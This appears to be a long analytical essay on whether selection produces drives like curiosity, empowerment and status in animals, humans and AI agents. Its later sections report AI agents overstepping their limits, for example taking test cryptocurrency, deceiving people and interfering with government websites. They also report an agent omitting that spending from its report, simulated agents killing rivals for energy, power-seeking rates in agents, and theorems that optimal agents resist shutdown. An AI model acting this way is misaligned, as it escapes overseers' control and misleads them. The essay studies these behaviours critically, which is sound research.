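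Wild birds show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Individual-level personality influences social foraging and collective behaviour in wild birds* reports a repeatability of 0.34 for exploration scores in great tits at Wytham, near Oxford, so only about a third of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between birds. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* found that the heritability of exploratory behavior in a wild population dropped rapidly during the first year of life. This drop would not occur if birds inherited a level of exploration that stayed fixed for life.

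Heritability measures how much of the difference between individuals comes from genes, not how strong a motive is or whether it is a drive at all. If every great tit had inherited exactly the same intense curiosity, the heritability of curiosity would be zero. The selection lines do show that these birds have heritable variation that an outer loop could act on.

The test may not measure curiosity either. According to *Endocrine mechanisms, behavioral phenotypes and plasticity*, birds that explore quickly also tend to take more risks, approach strange objects more readily, and behave more aggressively and dominantly. A strange room probably frightens a small bird, so a high score could reflect a lack of fear. Verbeek and colleagues, who devised the original test in the 1990s, found that the fast birds explored rather superficially and soon settled into routines, while the slow birds explored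 more thoroughly and noticed changes. If curiosity means a reward for information gain, the slow birds might well have more of it.

Which type does better in the wild depends on the year. In 2004 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues reported that exploration speed was related to adult survival in a Dutch population, but that the effect reversed between years and was always opposite in males and females. The reversals coincided with changes in the supply of beech nuts, an important winter food. Females have to compete for food when nuts are scarce, and boldness may help them do so. More birds survive the winter when nuts are plentiful, and males then face more competition for territories.

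Dingemanse and colleagues expect such reversals to keep both fast and slow birds in the population, but alternation alone may not be enough. Suppose that fast birds have a 60% chance of surviving a poor year and a 40% chance of surviving a rich one, and that slow birds have the reverse. A bird of either type then survives one year of each kind with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An intermediate bird with a 50% chance in each year does slightly better, at 0.25, so selection would gradually favour intermediate birds. Preserving the extremes may require something else, such as the opposite effects on the two sexes.

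The best level of exploration for great tits seems to change with the food supply and with what other birds are doing. Evolutionary search over learning agents might likewise produce a mix of more and less curious agents, instead of a uniformly curious population, if the environments shift or are competitive.

### Animals that avoid the unfamiliar

Many wild animals avoid new objects. In the 1950s the zoologist Anthony Barnett reported that wild brown rats avoid anything new in a familiar place, even a harmless box, and may eat less for days as a result. Laboratory rats, which are the same species but have been bred in cages for many generations, tend to approach and investigate. Avoiding new things makes wild rats hard to poison, which suggests why selection would favour it. This behaviour also fits the theoretical result that exploring stops being worthwhile once the risk of death is high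 enough.

Orangutans show that the difference need not come from breeding. In 2015, Sofia Forss and colleagues showed wild and zoo orangutans the same kinds of unfamiliar objects. In the wild, they placed the objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed the animals with motion-triggered cameras. The wild orangutans came closer as the objects grew familiar, but avoided touching them over many encounters in ten months. The zoo orangutans explored the objects immediately.

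Zoo orangutans have had few generations to evolve, so most of this difference must come from how they live. They have no predators, plenty of spare time and regular contact with people who hand them new things. Selection appears to have given orangutans a capacity for curiosity that they show when life is safe, and a strong tendency towards caution otherwise. A fixed novelty bonus rewards exploration whether or not it is safe. The learned reward in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did change with circumstances, but it responded to what was left to find and not to danger.

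Caution towards the unfamiliar is a general drive too, much like the dislike of unpredictable places that helped Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird.

The orangutan findings also cast some doubt on the laboratory evidence. The puzzle-solving monkeys, the monkeys at the window and the two macaques that wanted advance information about their water all lived in captivity, where strange things rarely do any harm. The experiments still show what these species can find rewarding, but they probably exaggerate how often wild members of the same species act on it.

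### Whether people seek knowledge or control

Experiments on animals rarely separate curiosity from empowerment, because an animal may both learn from an unfamiliar object and find new things to do with it. The computer game *Little Alchemy 2* makes the two easier to tell apart. Players start with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combine them in pairs to make new objects, up to 720 in all. Water and earth make mud, for example. The game gives no points, so its only reward is the appearance of new objects.

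In 2023 Franziska Brändle and colleagues analysed data from 29,493 players. A player who wants to reduce uncertainty should favour elements they have seldom tried, while one who wants empowerment should favour combinations likely to produce an object that combines with many others. A human figure, for example, can go with tools, animals, buildings and much else. Another object may be just as new to the player but combine with little else.

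Players looked for combinations that would work, but they also tended to make objects that would let them make more objects. This preference for empowerment helped to predict their choices. Uncertainty also influenced what they chose, though a model based on it left much of their behavior unexplained. Other researchers have since given the same game to language models.

The preference for empowerment disappeared in a version without recognisable objects, where players had no everyday knowledge about what might combine with what and could not tell which of two meaningless symbols would have more uses. People therefore estimate their future options with knowledge acquired over a lifetime, so a newborn could not do the same calculation.

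Brändle and colleagues describe their finding as a drive for empowerment and a form of intrinsic motivation, but the preference may not be built in. A player of the game who only wants to discover as many objects as possible has an excellent reason to make versatile ones first, and for that player seeking empowerment is instrumental. The test proposed for exploration would work here too. With only one attempt left, a versatile object adds no more to the total than any other new object, so a player who still preferred to make it would show something closer to a drive.

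### Status and reproductive success

People in every known society care about their standing, which makes status-seeking the most obvious candidate for a general drive that selection has built into humans. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, distinguishes dominance, which comes from aggression, threats and intimidation, from prestige, which comes from being competent or useful to others. People may have separate motives for seeking each kind of rank.

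Selection could favour a desire for rank only if rank helped people leave descendants. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi tested this for men in a 2016 meta-analysis of 288 statistical associations from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. The measures of status were physical formidability, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. The measures of reproductive success included number of wives or partners, births, child deaths and surviving children.

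The overall correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was positive but weak, at 0.19, so status accounted for less than 4% of the variation. The correlation for other primates was 0.80. Von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected that status might matter less among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian than farmers or herders, but they found no significant difference. The benefit of status came more from having more children than from keeping them alive.

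A correlation of 0.19 is small, but selection can do a lot with a small advantage. Suppose that wanting status correlates 0.3 with having it and affects reproduction in no other way. Wanting status then correlates 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057 with reproductive success. Suppose also that 40% of the variation in this desire is heritable, and that the standard deviation of reproductive success is 70% of its mean. If selection acts only on men, the desire should rise by

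½ × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.057 ≈ 0.008 standard deviations per generation

At that rate, it would take about 125 generations, or roughly 3,000 years, to rise by one standard deviation. These numbers are guesses, and any harm from ambition, such as getting killed in fights, would slow or reverse the process. Still, the size of the effect does not rule out selection for a status drive.

The evidence doesn't establish such a drive either, because the meta-analysis didn't measure how much men wanted status. A strong, healthy man may gain both status and children without caring much about status. Having many relatives can also bring political influence, so reproductive success may partly cause status. Even if status does cause reproductive success, selection might have given people only the intelligence to notice that status is useful. The data also leave out women, for whom the benefits of status could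 differ in size or kind.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* makes the stronger claim that natural selection gave many people an abstract concept, status, as a long-term target, and that they use their intelligence to work out what counts as status in each new setting. Such a drive would be unusually general, since what brings status differs so much between, say, a hunting camp and a university. But "status" is a loose term, and if it covers wanting to lead, wanting to be liked, and wanting to be associated with a famous singer, then almost any social behaviour will look like status-seeking.

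### One drive for control, or many separate drives

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about neuroscience and AI, have long disagreed about how much of human motivation natural selection had to specify. They agree that the brain contains a powerful general learning system that needs some inborn signal to learn from. Cannell thinks the signal is simple, while Byrnes thinks it has many parts.

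In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that no brain could plan directly for reproduction because it comes so long after birth, around 100 billion steps of neural activity by his estimate. He concludes that selection favored empowerment, a short-term goal that is useful for nearly everything else. On this account, the desires for knowledge, wealth, status and fun all come from a single drive for control. The main exceptions are sex and the feelings of empathy and love that bind people to family and allies.

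Cannell explains the fear of death in the same way. Babies have no concept of death, so selection could hardly have given them an innate fear of it. But a drive for empowerment would make people fear death once they understood it, because death removes all their options. Cannell explains status-seeking similarly. An infant learns to control its limbs, then discovers that its parents' moods and beliefs affect what happens to it. Cannell argues that a general learning signal applies equally to the position of an arm and the opinion of a parent, so the child tries to influence both.

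Byrnes agrees that a clear-headed person trying to gain control over the future would stay healthy, make allies, learn skills and save money, but he doubts that an infant could work out which actions give it that control. Which actions are empowering depends on circumstances. Carrying lock picks, for example, may or may not be empowering, depending on where you will be that afternoon. It also depends on species. Practising flapping its arms is empowering for a newborn bat, but the newborn doesn't know that bats fly. Byrnes thinks that selection over many generations built empowering behaviour into each species as separate drives to grasp, stand, play, avoid heights and so on.

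Cannell replies that the baby only has to try whatever its body allows and favour the movements that have the most effect, so a bat will flap its long arms and a human baby will flail its short ones. This answers the bat example fairly well, and the block-moving agents described earlier did learn to use different bodies in different ways. However, those agents had an exact model of their world from the start. Cannell himself raises the related difficulty that some sequence of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to you, so by the simplest formula for empowerment, that fortune is already yours. A usable estimate has to include only the actions the agent could actually find, and a newborn has almost no basis for judging which those are.

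Cannell describes curiosity as a subgoal of empowerment, because an agent has to learn how the world works before it can control it. But an untrained infant has no model of the world, so it can't reason its way to that subgoal. It would have to find learning rewarding from the start, and Cannell does mostly agree that curiosity is innate. Byrnes also treats curiosity as innate, and derives the pursuit of control from it. A curious person learns how the world works and then sees, by ordinary means-end reasoning, that money and allies help with almost any plan. Cannell and Byrnes therefore mostly agree that there is a drive for curiosity, but disagree about drives for control and status.

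The two sides are closer on death than they first appear. Byrnes offered staying alive as an example of an innate motive, then conceded that people mostly learn to avoid death and used bodily injury instead, which pain teaches them to avoid. The new example helps his side because people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even when they know that the damage will last. Injury reduces a person's options, so a strong general drive for control should protect them, but in practice it seems to be a poor replacement for the specific drive to avoid pain.

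### Whether status needs a drive of its own

Byrnes thinks that people have an inborn drive to feel liked and admired. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes that a single circuit produces this drive together with compassion and spite. The circuit makes it rewarding to sense a friend's pleasure or an enemy's distress. If the friend's pleasure comes from thinking about you, the circuit makes it rewarding to be liked. He later renamed the drive "Approval Reward". He suspects that the desire for dominance has a different source, which fits the distinction Zeng and colleagues draw between the two kinds of rank.

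His evidence is that the desire for admiration starts early, occurs in every culture, and persists when admiration brings no further benefit. He adds that some people care about status much more than others, partly for genetic reasons, which would be strange if they had all learned that status is useful. Cannell answers that genes could produce these differences by changing the balance between curiosity and control. Cannell is right that heritability does little to settle whether the drive for status is innate, because a behavior can be partly heritable without having its own innate drive. Twin studies have found, for example, that the amount of television children watch is partly heritable.

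Byrnes's proposed mechanism is also speculative. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, he says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark another person as friend or enemy. A reader also objected that a desire for approval could keep people punishing rule-breakers once everyone expects and admires such punishment, but doesn't explain how the practice began. Byrnes suggests that it began with ordinary conflicts of interest, in which people get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse. In his account, others then learned to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and people began to use anger to win approval.

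Cannell's theory is simpler, partly because it leaves out how an infant would estimate its empowerment. Byrnes's theory can accommodate nearly any behaviour, since he can add another drive whenever he needs one. Better evidence would come from situations in which the usual benefits of status and control no longer occur together.

| Situation | Drive for empowerment | Drive for approval | Neither drive, only means-end reasoning |
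|---|---|---|---|
| Switches that light lamps and affect nothing else | Keeps using them | Loses interest | Loses interest |
| Secret influence over people who will never know | Wants it | Doesn't want it for itself | Wants it only if it serves another goal |
| Admiration from a stranger, with no later effects | Mostly indifferent | Wants it | Indifferent |

Everyday experience suggests that most people enjoy a stranger's praise, which favours Byrnes. But praise has come before real benefits throughout their lives, so they may have learned to value it. A reward learned this way, called a secondary reward, should fade if the benefits stop. An experiment would therefore have to offer the same praise many times, with no benefit attached, and check whether people tire of it faster than of a primary reward such as sweet food.

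Infants have had less time to learn. In 1969 Carolyn and David Rovee tied ribbons from the ankles of babies around ten weeks old to mobiles above their cots, so that kicking made the mobiles move. The babies soon kicked much more. Babies who watched a mobile move without controlling it did not increase their kicking in the same way. Cannell's theory predicts this, but it would also be explained if babies simply liked seeing the mobile move and kicked to make that happen. A fairer test would let babies choose between a mobile they control and one that moves just as much by itself.

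Brain stimulation could also provide evidence of a drive for status. Researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat by activating a particular group of neurons in its hypothalamus, which is very direct evidence of a hunger drive. Byrnes has looked for a similar report of stimulation making a person feel high in status, but hasn't found one.

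## Evidence from language-model agents

A person's wish for control or admiration may be inborn or learned. When a language model behaves as if it had such a wish, it may also be imitating the people whose writing it learned from.

Developers train the leading models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people who were curious, afraid of death and concerned about their standing. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success on tasks such as fixing software. A model that collects passwords it doesn't need could therefore be copying something from its training text, reasoning that the passwords might help later, or acting from a habit that formed because collecting them often preceded success. The AI researcher Alex Turner has described the last of these as a route to power-seeking.

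Selection among learners might contribute too, since companies compare many ways of training a model and keep those that score well. But outsiders rarely see the versions companies reject, so they can't tell what this process favours.

The definition of a drive also doesn't fit these models well. A deployed model usually gets no reward while it works and adapts only to what is in its context, much like the memory-based agents that learned to explore without a novelty bonus. The nearest equivalent to a drive is a preference that the model has in every task and acts on even when doing so doesn't help with the task.

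### Language models in Little Alchemy 2

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave four language models the alchemy game in which human players had favoured versatile objects. Each model made 500 attempts to combine two objects into a new one. Before each attempt, it received the rules, a list of its objects and the results of its earlier attempts.

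The researchers scored each object e for uncertainty, where T is the number of attempts so far and tₑ is how many of them used that object:

U(e) = √[ log T / (tₑ + 1) ]

After 100 attempts, an unused object scores 2.15 and one used eight times scores 0.72. For empowerment, they took estimates from the neural network that the authors of the human study had trained:

E(c) = P(c works) × Σ P(c makes i) × E(i)

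Here c is a combination, i is an object it might make, and E(i) reflects what that object could lead to. A human figure leads to 83 new objects and an alien leads to one. If E(i) were equal to those numbers, a combination with a 20% chance of making the human would score 16.6, while one certain to make the alien would score 1. The researchers measured how well each score predicted which objects a player chose.

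| Player | Objects found in 500 attempts | Weight on empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9 | Near zero |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25 | Near zero |
| GPT-4o | 35 | Near zero |
| Humans | 42 | Clearly positive |
| o1 | 177 | Higher than humans |

The three weaker models based their choices mainly on uncertainty. When their choices were made more random, they relied more on uncertainty but no more on empowerment. The exception, o1, had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did about as well as people.

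Pan and colleagues also examined the layers of LLaMA 3.1 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. Uncertainty was easiest to detect in layer 2 and empowerment in layer 72, while the model's choices were already most predictable from layer 1. They conclude that such models make choices before they process information about empowerment. The order may have a simpler cause, since the uncertainty score only requires counting past uses, while judging an object's versatility requires identifying the object.

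All of these models had learned from human writing, so if imitation were enough to produce empowerment-seeking, GPT-4o should have shown more of it. The behavior appeared in o1, which suggests that it comes from means-end reasoning, and such reasoning may also explain the human players' choices. However, o1 might have memorized recipes for the game, which are easy to find online. The empowerment scores also rose after each success, so a model that kept using whatever had just worked could appear to seek empowerment.

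The study did not include the test for a drive, in which the player knows that only one attempt is left. Its newest model dates from January 2025. Given the jump from GPT-4o to o1, the models of late 2026 may not play like either.

### Survival under scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put. They could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents these rules, including death at zero energy, but did not instruct them to survive.

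In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, the researchers told a single agent to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or across poison, which they warned would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked after being told it was a game | Pursued treasure by safe path | Pursued treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
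| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami describe this as evidence of survival instincts, which they think the models absorbed from human text. But the results don't look much like a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but always went into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it gave away some of its own energy in 83% of trials. Refusing to enter the poison may not have been disobedience, since an agent that expects to die on the way has little chance of delivering the treasure.

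The samples are also small. The published averages are consistent with six trials per condition, with GPT-4o attacking in five under the original instructions and in one when the instructions called the world a simulation game. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because it no longer treated the threat as real. It may equally have been playing a different role, since the original instructions resemble many stories about desperate survivors.

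In a larger simulation with plentiful food, GPT-4.1 mini's agents settled down once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o's agents kept moving around the map. This continued movement looks more like a drive to explore, but GPT-4o's agents might still have expected to need more food later.

None of this shows selection. Agents in the larger simulations had offspring, but each child was the same model with the same general instructions, so an aggressive agent could not pass on a greater tendency to attack. In the two-agent test, both agents had far too little energy to reproduce.

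In a similar simulation, *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks made up 9–14% of actions even under moderate pressure to survive. The attacks disappeared when every agent survived and they competed for mates instead. The paper likens the models' training text to "genetic memory". This comparison is reasonable if it means that the text carries traces of human evolution. However, that evolution acted on the people who wrote the text, not on the models.

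### Selection on agents' instructions

Selection requires agents that differ, pass on their differences, and leave different numbers of successors. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its own file exactly has successors but no variation, so it cannot evolve.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) met all three conditions by letting the agents' instructions vary. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for pay over 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose instructions were rewritten from a successful agent's. The agents received neither the payment rule nor any feedback.

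One market fined agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for each output token, regardless of accuracy. In a third condition, the researchers replaced agents at random.

| What the market charged for | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
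| Nothing (random replacement) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the second market, accuracy collapsed even though nothing rewarded wrong answers, because the model gets such sums right only when it writes out its working. An outer loop that doesn't score acquisition could similarly make agents more acquisitive, if acquisitive agents tended to do better on something it does score. But Pilgrim and colleagues' agents evolved nothing as general as acquisitiveness. Their instructions came to include phrases such as "you are a silent calculator" in one market and "double-check your calculations" in the other.

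Accuracy rose under random replacement, possibly because the rewriting model tends to write careful instructions, but the rise was not statistically significant. The agents also had no memory between rounds, so the experiment tested selection among agents that did not learn.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an outer loop over capable agents. It started with one coding agent, a program that let a language model run commands and edit files. The agent studied its own failures, proposed an improvement and rewrote its code to add it. The researchers tested the new version, archived it if it could still edit code, and then chose another parent. The rewrites could change the program around the model but not the model itself.

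After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20%. It also outperformed the starting agent when both ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, the starting agent solved 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

The changes that survived were tools and procedures. The agent learned to view only part of a file, replace a specific piece of text, take account of its earlier attempts, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The changes Zhang and colleagues highlight do not include a drive for knowledge or resources.

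In the outer loop, the rule for choosing parents acted something like a novelty bonus. It favoured agents that scored well and had few working offspring, so the search kept returning to neglected branches. Progress was worse without the archive. But the researchers wrote this rule, and the agents could not change it. The rule may also have reduced the need for any single agent to be curious, since the outer loop did much of the exploring.

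Its successor also lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the median score for predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71, and the score for designing robot rewards rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The zero is misleading, because the first agent failed mainly by giving answers in the wrong format. The evolved improvement procedures also worked in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They raised the median score from 0 to 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original procedure produced no improvement.

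The hyperagents acquired a memory of past results, a record of which changes had helped, checklists, and notes on how the robot simulator worked. In one run, the system also tried something closer to a motive by telling the paper reviewer to be "rigorous and critical". It found the results unreliable and recorded the lesson "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". Later versions first listed a paper's weaknesses and then applied fixed rules. This is a direct example of an outer loop replacing an attitude with a procedure, though it comes from only one run.

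A hyperagent also learned to adjust the scale of its changes to the number of rounds left. Its instructions suggested fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained and called for cautious fixes when two or fewer did. This behavior would be expected from an agent that explores as a means to an end rather than from a fixed drive for novelty. The starting agent already received the number of rounds left, so the hyperagent only had to learn how to use that number.

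These systems could easily have missed a useful drive. The models wrote each change to raise a score, so the candidates resemble what a software engineer would try. The agents also worked in isolated environments with strict limits on time and computing power, where a drive to acquire more resources could have helped them little.

The searches were also short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs in which language models evolved programs rather than agents. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, and about 30% of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. If searches over agents are similar, selection has few steps in which to build up a motive.

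### Agents that take more than a task needs

In 2026, laboratories and evaluators reported several cases of agents exceeding their permissions. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI acted on real outside systems. In the most serious case, according to *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026), an agent tried to deceive real people to reach its objective, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

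An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency meant for testing in order to finish a coding task, Dent (2026) reported in *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. Ofonagoro (2026) adds in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that the agent left the spending out of its report. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

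The cryptocurrency and the deception both served a goal that someone had set. This is consistent with persistence on a task, but an agent that also valued money or access for its own sake might have done the same. Such incidents also come to light because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured how often language-model agents sought power under controlled conditions. Seven models, all older than the leading ones of late 2026, worked as administrators of a simulated computer system on 2,800 tasks in total. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, such as gathering resources or access beyond what the task required, and human reviewers confirmed 40. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

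The behaviour was more common in longer tasks. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those finished in five or fewer. Part of this difference must come from longer tasks offering more chances to overstep, and unnecessary actions themselves make a task longer. Still, the difference fits persistence better than a constant drive to gain access. The record of Grok 4 Fast, which tended to give up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, also fits persistence better.

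Azarm and colleagues warned some agents that a low success rate would lead to their termination, to separate an intrinsic tendency to seek power from the effect of outside pressure. The judge flagged power-seeking in 1.0% of tasks with this warning alone and 2.0% without it, so the threat did not make it more common. But power-seeking without the threat doesn't necessarily reflect an intrinsic drive, because the researchers had chosen tasks in which extra access could seem useful.

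A better test would give agents an easy task, spare time afterward, and access to resources that could not help with any assigned task. Two of the models sometimes kept working after finishing a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro started on later tasks in the queue, apparently treating the list as permission. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to fix earlier failures, mostly when it faced termination, and its stated reason was to raise its success rate above the 70% threshold.

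## Whether selected drives would lead to power-seeking

An AI agent could seek power as a means to something else, even if selection had not built in a drive for it. Or training might have made power rewarding in itself. In the first case, the agent should lose interest once power stops helping, but in the second it would keep seeking it.

### Power as a means to almost any goal

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. None of these requires a built-in reward, so they are not drives in the sense used so far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to the word for a similar reason, pointing out that most people fill in their tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

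*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk on the same paper, gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot cannot play once it is turned off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which would help it play more or better, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them. Finally, it has a reason to protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal might not play chess.

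Bostrom argued that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Most later authors use this form of the claim, which is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and resources. He also noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. A curious agent would still want that knowledge.

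### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

The reward function R assigns each state a numerical reward, V*(s) is the maximum total discounted reward an agent could collect from state s onwards, and γ is again the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front rescales the result to a single step.

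Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave the shutdown state gets an average reward of 0.5, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can choose either of two states and stay there gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages 0.67. With n such states to choose from, power is n / (n + 1).

The main theorems cover every way of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. They hold for any starting reward function, so the rewards need not be random. Suppose that going left gives the agent a small set of options, while going right gives it a copy of that set and some extra options. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes, going right is optimal for at least as many reassignments as going left. The core of the proof is that whenever a reward function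 makes going left better, exchanging the small set's rewards with those of its copy makes going right better.

Shutdown is the extreme case because it leaves the agent in a single state. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, dying immediately leaves the game on one final screen for ever, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach. For most reward functions over the game's states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid dying immediately.

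"Most" in the original theorems means at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee to three-quarters in a small example where the agent can settle in shutdown or in one of three other states. In Pac-Man, as few as one in a million reward functions may favour immediate death.

These results cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. They also assume that reward depends only on the present state, so they do not directly cover a novelty bonus, which depends on how often the agent has visited that state. Turner and colleagues described a world in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they said it was not yet formally understood when and why power-seeking takes power away from someone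 else.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis without assuming that agents add up rewards over time. It defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one situation allows everything that another allows, and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a dead agent can change nothing. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and energy fit this definition less well, because the assumption that they help with every possible goal is an idealisation.

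The prediction often fails when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

| Agent's goal | Expected success if it can rule one outcome out | Expected success if it can make one outcome likelier |
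|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 0.83 |
| Reach one good outcome | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Nobody can say which power an agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem. The thesis predicts most for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive under nearly any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power and each would have to give up a lot to try.

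### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these arguments establish much less than people use them to support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third would establish a catastrophic risk. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

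On this view, Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown but give almost no argument for the step from there to disempowering humanity. Their definition counts any improvement in an agent's position as a gain in power, so an agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales also counts as seeking power.

Thorstad also proposes a counterexample that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available in the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to divert dangerous ones. If they would not, because one sheep-counting state is much like another, then counting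 states is also a poor guide to how they would respond to shutdown.

The second possibility is the more serious problem, because the number of states in a model depends partly on how finely somebody chose to divide up the world, and an agent's behaviour should not depend on that choice. But the objection does not apply to Omohundro's chess robot, because its reason to stay switched on comes from its goal of playing chess and does not depend on counting reward functions.

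Thorstad's other main complaint is that we learn little about the agents people will actually build by reassigning rewards. For example, a person might value helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped could exist, but the first person could not easily have become like that. Thorstad (2024) makes the same complaint in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objecting that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

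Thorstad's argument is weaker when he appeals to the moral understanding of language models. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. But an answer to a question is limited evidence about what an agent does during a long task, and several agents in 2026 exceeded their permissions while doing fairly ordinary work. Still, nothing those agents did came close to seeking control over humanity, so the distinction between degrees of power-seeking remains sound.

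An outer loop is relevant to this dispute because it does not choose reward functions at random. If it selected a drive for control, the agent would seek power whatever its other goals were, and predicting this would not require a counting argument.

### Power as something an agent values for itself

Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorems, later argued that ordinary training could produce such an agent without anyone searching over reward functions. The argument has six premises:

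1. People will set up AI agents to complete tasks reliably and without supervision.
2. Doing so will strengthen whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power of some kind.
4. Agents will complete those tasks by gaining it.
5. Training will therefore strengthen power-seeking over and over again.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will come to favour power for the agent's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

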